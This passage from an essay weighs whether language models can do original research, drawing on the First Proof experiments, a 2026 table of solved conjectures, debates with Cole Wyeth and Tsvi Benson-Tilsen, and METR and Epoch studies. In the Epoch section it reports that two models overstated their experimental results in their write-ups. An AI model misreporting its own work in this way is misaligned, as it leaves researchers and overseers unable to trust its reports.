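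Luck doesn't explain the model's 372 successes, because nobody finds a long, valid proof the way someone wins a lottery. A checked proof is correct however many other attempts failed. The 4,000 are therefore irrelevant to whether the model has ever done original mathematics, though they matter to a mathematician who wants to know what to expect when giving it a problem. They also don't show that the model does worse than people, since mathematicians fail at many hard problems too and rarely publish a count.

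Other researchers fix the list of problems before they start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws its problems at random from a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians, so that no one can favour problems that suit a machine.

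### First Proof

An experiment from February 2026 meets most of these conditions. In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians and computer scientists (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not previously posted the answers or mentioned them in a talk. They put encrypted answers online and released the key on 13 February, about a week after the questions. AI systems could search the internet without restriction because the answers could not be found there.

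Anyone could take part in First Proof, and there was no formal grading. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten. But some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was often hard to tell how much of the work people had done. The rules barred human mathematical input, yet the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes OpenAI's first attempts as a "chaotic sprint" with prompting that broke the rules.

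The organizers therefore ran the systems themselves in the next two rounds.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The participants | The organizers | The organizers |
| Human help | Banned but not checked | None: one attempt, 24 hours | None: one attempt, 24 hours |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Online discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
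| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Best single system | Not measured | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions for June. Problem contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no record. Referees knew the solutions only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution with an error still passed if the referee was sure an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

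Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new about their proofs and how hard they had found them. Richard Schwartz, for example, had adapted a problem from his own published work on paper Möbius bands. He wrote that a system could either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate the argument, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a solution unlike his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument, and some solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him. Because of Schwartz's statement, everyone could agree that the systems had shown real skill in recognizing and adapting an old idea but hadn't come up with a new one.

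How long a problem took people to solve was a poor guide to whether an AI system would solve it. One system found a correct proof for a problem about random processes that had taken the three mathematicians who set it four to five weeks. Its proof took a different route from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time.

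For October, the organizers introduced scores from −1 to 1, so that a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a pass mark of 0.5 and the number of correct solutions from each system. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls several models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Another harness solved four. Anthropic's harness solved three and declined to answer five. A system built on a model that anyone can download solved none.

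The improvement since June looks large, but ten problems is a small sample. A system with an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem would get seven or fewer right in about a third of batches, and nine or more in slightly over a third. Attribution also remained weak. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for attribution and correctness.

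First Proof does well on four of the five conditions but, by design, lacks most of the fifth, importance. Many of the questions are steps in larger projects and wouldn't be worth publishing by themselves. People had already solved all of them, so First Proof tests whether a machine can find what is new to it, which is Boden's psychological kind of creativity. Famous open problems are important and their solutions are new to the world, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account of how the machine solved them. The best case for originality combines the two kinds of evidence, because the company's account of a famous problem is easier to believe if its system has also solved nine private problems under supervision.

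Neither kind of evidence covers all of research. Abouzaid and colleagues say they test only its last and best-specified stage, after someone has found the right question and the concepts for answering it. As of June, they still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Anyone who means those things by "original research" should say so before the next batch, which First Proof plans for January 2027.

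### Where checking is expensive

Grading 39 short solutions in June took about 30 specialists and a two-day meeting, even in a subject where experts usually end up agreeing. In biology, checking a result may take months of laboratory work. Anthropic's agents could find an unusual set of genes in a database within a day, but in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes encoded by those genes did.

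Picking a result from many tries is a much more serious problem when checking is expensive. Suppose a company's AI proposes 1,000 new drug targets, of which 10 are real. A quick laboratory test detects 80 per cent of the real ones but wrongly approves 5 per cent of the others. The company then has 8 real discoveries and about 50 false ones, and if it announces one at random, there is about a one in seven chance that it is real. If Lean checks the proofs, a company can attempt as many mathematical problems as it likes without accumulating false results in this way.

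The remedy is to publish all the system's predictions before anyone tests them. An independent laboratory then tests a random sample, mixed with predictions by human specialists, without knowing which came from the machine. This costs far more than checking a proof in Lean, so there will be fewer such tests, and by the time the results arrive, newer systems will have replaced the ones that made the predictions.

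The other conditions are also harder to apply outside mathematics. Two mathematicians can usually tell whether they have proved the same theorem, but two laboratories may describe the same enzyme in different terms and disagree about who found it first. In history or philosophy, there may be no experiment that could show a new interpretation is wrong. Judges can still compare a machine's essay with scholars' essays without knowing who wrote which, but a favorable verdict would show only that the machine's essay is as persuasive as good human work.

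## A prediction of 2025 tested: that language models cannot do original research

Early in 2025 it was hard to name anything a language model had discovered. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical theories of ideal intelligent agents, thought the models had not passed a crucial test. "They have never done anything important," he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. In a passage that Demski quotes, Wyeth said the models had proved no theorem anyone cares about, written nothing anyone would want to read even a year later, and made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", although they seemed to have memorized more than any person could.

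Wyeth called this a "crux" for how soon AGI might arrive. On the forum, a crux is a point that would change someone's mind about a larger question if it turned out to be wrong.

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and science, raised a similar puzzle. He said that language models had memorized nearly every known fact but hadn't, "as far as I know, made a single new discovery". METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, quotes him in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026).

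Wyeth and Patel were describing the past, and they may well have been right about it. But Demski thought Wyeth was also predicting that language models can apply standard methods to unfamiliar problems but can't do novel research. It is easy to assume that models can't do something because they haven't done it yet. Van Doorn, who had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, avoided this in 2024, when he took six months off work to finish some projects of his own. He told Quanta Magazine that he had thought he was still better at mathematics than an AI, "but who knows what it'll be in a year, two years, five years?"

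### What Wyeth said would count

Demski asked LessWrong's readers for counterexamples and offered a rumoured one. A chemist was stuck on one step of a synthesis and, after searching the internet without success, asked a language model. The model suggested a cause and a change of setup, and the change worked. The chemist kept searching but never found the idea anywhere. Demski tentatively concluded that language models had produced at least one new insight.

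He also had a reason to expect such insights. Researchers had trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris. A model that can combine scattered facts like this might also reach a conclusion that nobody has drawn before, although the conclusion in this case was not new.

When a reader complained that people could argue against any example, Wyeth answered that there was no hard line, but that a proof of "any open conjecture in mathematics which was not constructed for the purpose" would count. This criterion is better than most because it names a specific task, requires only one success, and rules out easy conjectures invented for a machine to prove. But Wyeth added that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production", which is different, because a long calculation can settle a conjecture without producing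 any new concept. He didn't say which standard would decide if a proof met only one of them, or how much human help a model could have.

Most of the examples that readers found in 2025 were weak. Google's "co-scientist" had proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result that a laboratory had not yet published. A reader then found that the laboratory had already published a related finding and had given that finding to the system.

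A better example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch project, was older than Wyeth's post. A language model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them built a larger "cap set" than anyone had found before. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, here with eight dimensions, in which no three lie on a line. One reply dismissed this as a "very non-central example" because the model was only one part of a larger search system. FunSearch also broke a record rather than proving a conjecture, so it didn't meet Wyeth's exact words. Still, "precisely zero" was probably already an exaggeration.

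Another reader cited a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models had suggested an interesting conjecture and found a more elegant proof than the human one, but they had also produced many wrong proofs, which the mathematicians threw out. Wyeth said the paper changed his mind slightly. He fairly objected that people had proved the results first and that the results might not be new. He also suggested that if the mathematicians had just been experimenting with the model, the conjecture would count as one constructed for the purpose. This stretches his exception too far. Staff at AI companies nearly always want to see what their models can do, so hardly any of their results could count on this reading.

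### The record of 2026

Scientific American wrote in early 2026 that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". By the end of November, AI systems had solved all of these:

| Date in 2026 | Problem, and when people posed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Erdős Problem 1196 (1966) | A proof of how large a certain sum can be for sets of large whole numbers in which none divides another |
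| May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) | A disproof: points in a plane can have more pairs exactly one unit apart than Erdős thought |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (1884) | A disproof: some maps that the conjecture says are reversible aren't |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture (2002) | A proof that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving NP-complete problems |
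| October | Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | A proof of a limit on how sharply waves can focus |
| November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | A proof that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if chance had placed them |
| November | VP versus VNP (late 1970s) | A proof that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent |

People posed all of these problems long before there were language models to solve them, so nobody designed them for language models. A model had probably met Wyeth's criterion before the first result in the table. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

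Anyone with some algebra and patience can check the Jacobian result. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the map is reversible near each point, and the conjecture said that the whole map must then be reversible by a map of the same kind. Writing u for 1 + xy, the counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to

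(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so you can't tell from (0, 2, 0) alone which point it came from. Levent Alpöge, who later worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, announced the formula on 20 July. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked a colleague for suggesting the problem and thanked the model, Claude Fable, for working during the World Cup final.

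Wyeth had also said that the models had made no new connections. The case most relevant to that claim is Erdős Problem 1196. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, explained that researchers since 1935 had always begun by translating such questions into probability, which the model did not do. He compared its proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of taste and convention. Terence Tao wrote that the proof revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit before. Lichtman, Tao and others then used the method to settle further conjectures.

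Outside mathematics, Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long assumed that, in the simplest approximation, gluons never scatter off each other in a certain way. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula showing they can do so under special conditions, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, called the result genuinely new but asked how far the method would generalize.

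Some of Wyeth's claims are harder to judge. Nobody can know yet what people will want to read in ten years. The Riemann proof is barely readable. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary prose, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians will still study the proof, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that they will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

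People can also disagree about what counts as "important". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but that people who harp on this don't understand how mathematics advances. Wyeth had asked for a theorem that anyone cares about, not a useful one, so the lack of an application is no defense of his claim.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that it was reasonable to suspect AI's earlier results of being famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but that this doubt was not reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, the problem people had most often named beforehand. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it to take until 2035. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude quickly gave up and improved a related result instead, which Scientific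 American reported under a headline that AI had not solved the thorniest problem in mathematics. Three months later, that failure turned out to have been very weak evidence of what the model could do with more guidance.

### What the doubters said afterwards

In autumn 2025 Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs after several wrong attempts, and that he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. Wyeth responded in *Cole Wyeth's Shortform* (2024), a thread he has kept adding to, that a model could falsify his claim by proving a conjecture that interested mathematicians. He wasn't sure whether Aaronson's example was enough, but said that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. He was less impressed when Aaronson added that the trick should have been obvious and that a person had since found a better one. That was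 reasonable, since Wyeth had new information about the example and didn't change his standard.

By late 2025 he thought his post wasn't holding up very well. He had underestimated how much models that reason at length would improve, and had doubted that training by trial and error would work so well on language models. He could have used that training as an excuse, since his post was about language models as he knew them in early 2025 and the later ones had much more of it, but he counted misjudging it as his own mistake.

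In early 2026 he also conceded a bet about AI progress to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the predictions in his post were probably wrong, and said that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. The famous theorems came after this. He changed his mind mostly because of other evidence, including a benchmark score for Claude Opus 4.6, and not because of the test he had called crucial. The test could still have been a crux, since a crux is something that would change someone's mind, even if other evidence changes it first.

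Patel said only what he knew of in April 2025, so his remark needs no retraction, but anyone who repeated it in December 2026 would be wrong. The results don't explain why systems with so much knowledge took so long to find anything new, which is the more interesting part of his puzzle. METR suggests one possible explanation, that developers began to train models directly on whether their answers worked instead of only on human writing.

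In August, Daniel Litt conceded his bet against AI-written papers. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces his statement from around February that he already expected to lose.

Thane Ruthenis, another doubter, had a different standard. He wrote in Wyeth's thread in 2025 that language models might become good at proving or disproving conjectures but not at coming up with new mathematical concepts. He added that he and Wyeth had perhaps disagreed from the beginning about what would count. His claim is narrower than Wyeth's, and he made it before the famous results, so he can keep it without moving the goalposts.

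Another LessWrong commenter proposed asking whether models can produce and recognize insights at least as often as human scientists do, instead of whether they have any at all. The commenter acknowledged that this replaces Wyeth's standard. The new question is probably more useful for anyone who wants to know how AI will affect science, but, as the commenter pointed out, one example is enough to refute Wyeth's original claim, even if the model got lucky.

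### Benson-Tilsen's objection to "research"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes on LessWrong about when AGI might arrive, has the best reply to the record of 2026. When a reader asked whether the first AI solutions to Erdős problems had changed his mind, he answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate." He said he had always tried to avoid discussing whether AI can "do math/science research" because he considered that a poor category.

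He compared it to "programming", which covers both adjusting the layout of a web page and inventing a new algorithm. A system that can adjust a layout is a programmer in some sense, but we can't conclude that it will soon invent algorithms. He wrote that most examples of a category are not its most powerful examples. Similarly, proving something nobody has proved before is a broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting, and a system might prove many new things without thinking of such a concept.

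This reply doesn't move the goalposts, as long as he had avoided the category beforehand, and he could quote an earlier essay in which he made the argument. It also fits what happened in 2025, when people on both sides treated "novel insight" as one thing and then disagreed about every example. Nor does it ignore the evidence, because he said he would be surprised if mathematicians took lots of concepts directly from a model's reasoning, found them interesting and built further theory on them. In an earlier comment he had called producing original mathematical concepts a "fairly strong indicator of general intelligence".

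He later weakened this, writing that even if models did produce such concepts, it wouldn't be mind-blowing to learn that "interesting new concept" was a poor category too, and that models could produce one without coming much closer to general intelligence. He may be right, since people have often been wrong about such markers. But someone could use a reservation like this to explain away any result. If he would treat new concepts as weak evidence of general intelligence, he should treat their absence as weak evidence against it.

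By his standard, the method from Problem 1196 is a promising case. Mathematicians took an idea from a model's output, found it interesting and used it to prove other things. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. But two cases are not "lots", and a new construction isn't necessarily a concept that anyone will use again.

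He could make the standard binding by giving a number and a date. For example, he might say he will change his mind if, by the end of 2028, ten definitions or methods that first appeared in a model's output have each played a central part in at least five papers by mathematicians who don't work for AI companies. A panel would have to decide what counts as central, and people would have to publish their exchanges with the models to show where each idea came from. He would also have to say now how much he would change his mind.

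### Where discovery has not sped up

Tests of AI research support the view that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to everything people call research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which AI agents worked on two questions that human researchers had not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

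In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set models the narrower problem of inventing a better method of training AI, and compared their inventions with a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

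Three research questions are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. But the exaggerated write-ups suggest a weakness that matters in most research. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean will reject an invalid proof however the model describes it, but researchers running experiments have to notice disappointing results themselves.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* examines the overall rate of discovery instead of testing particular models. METR had AI agents collect the records of many fields and checked whether progress sped up after January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in security, a likely one in mathematics and none in optimization, which here means making programs faster or better.

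| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points gained a year | No acceleration |
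| Upper limit on the work needed to multiply very large tables of numbers | Six small improvements from 2010 to 2024, all by people | No improvement |

More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and many of the new security flaws were minor. For mathematics, METR also checked existing lists of open problems and found only three that someone had solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. METR published the note in August, before the results from October and November, which make the case for mathematics much stronger.

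The lack of progress in optimization is more puzzling. If models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as Arvind Narayanan's idea about feedback implies, optimization should be among the things they do best. For example, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible gives every entry an exact time. Yet in one such contest, AI systems had made only five of the credited improvements, which accounted for a fairly small share of the overall gain. METR suggests that people may have spent less on optimization than on security, that the problems may be harder for language models, or that AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. If secrecy is the reason, we can learn little from the public record about what the models can do.

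This supports Benson-Tilsen's point that we can't predict success at one kind of research from success at another. It doesn't support the prediction that language models can't do original research, since a chemist who would make a poor archaeologist still does research.

### From solving problems to thinking

Enthusiasts often treat the results of 2026 as proof that language models think. Spelled out, the argument is:

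1. Language models have solved famous open problems.
2. Nobody had the solutions, so the models can't have copied them.
3. Whatever solves a famous open problem without copying the solution is thinking.
4. So language models think.

The first premise is true, but the results differ in how much the model did by itself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument, so they solved the problem together. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196, so this result, though much less famous, is better evidence of what a model can do alone. METR adds that even a simple prompt can hide human expertise in choosing the problem, training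 the model and checking the answer.

The second premise rules out the crudest explanation, that the models worked like Ned Block's lookup machine, because nobody could have stored a proof that didn't exist. The models certainly used methods they had learned from human work, but they still had to figure out which methods would fit together.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Hofstadter said much the same about chess, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat everyone by searching. But plain search can't explain the proofs. Even if there were only ten possible moves at each step, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10^100 sequences, and no computer could try them all. A model must have some way of recognizing which steps are promising. Deep Blue also needed a way to recognize promising moves, but its programmers had told it what to look for, whereas the models learned this.

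Whether that amounts to thinking depends on what the word means. If it means getting the results that thinking people get, the models think, at least in mathematics. We mostly don't know whether they use human methods, but in Problem 1196 the model succeeded by avoiding the step that people always took. The proofs don't show that models learn as efficiently as people, because the models had trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read. They are also not evidence either way about whether a model feels anything when it finds a proof.

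People who relied on the lack of discoveries in 2025 still have to change their minds by some amount. Suppose a doubter thought there was a 5 per cent chance that language models were capable of original thought. Suppose she also believed that models with this ability had a 50 per cent chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2026, and models without it only 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, her 5 per cent should now be

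(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0250 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72.

She can avoid this by deciding that models without original thought were quite likely to solve such problems after all. But then the failure of models to solve them before 2025 was only weak evidence that they lacked original thought.

She could also say, as Hofstadter did about chess, that she used to believe mathematics required thought and now sees that it doesn't. But Hofstadter could point to how Deep Blue worked. Nobody can yet describe in comparable detail how a language model found the proof for Problem 1196, so a doubter who says it did so without thinking still has to explain how.
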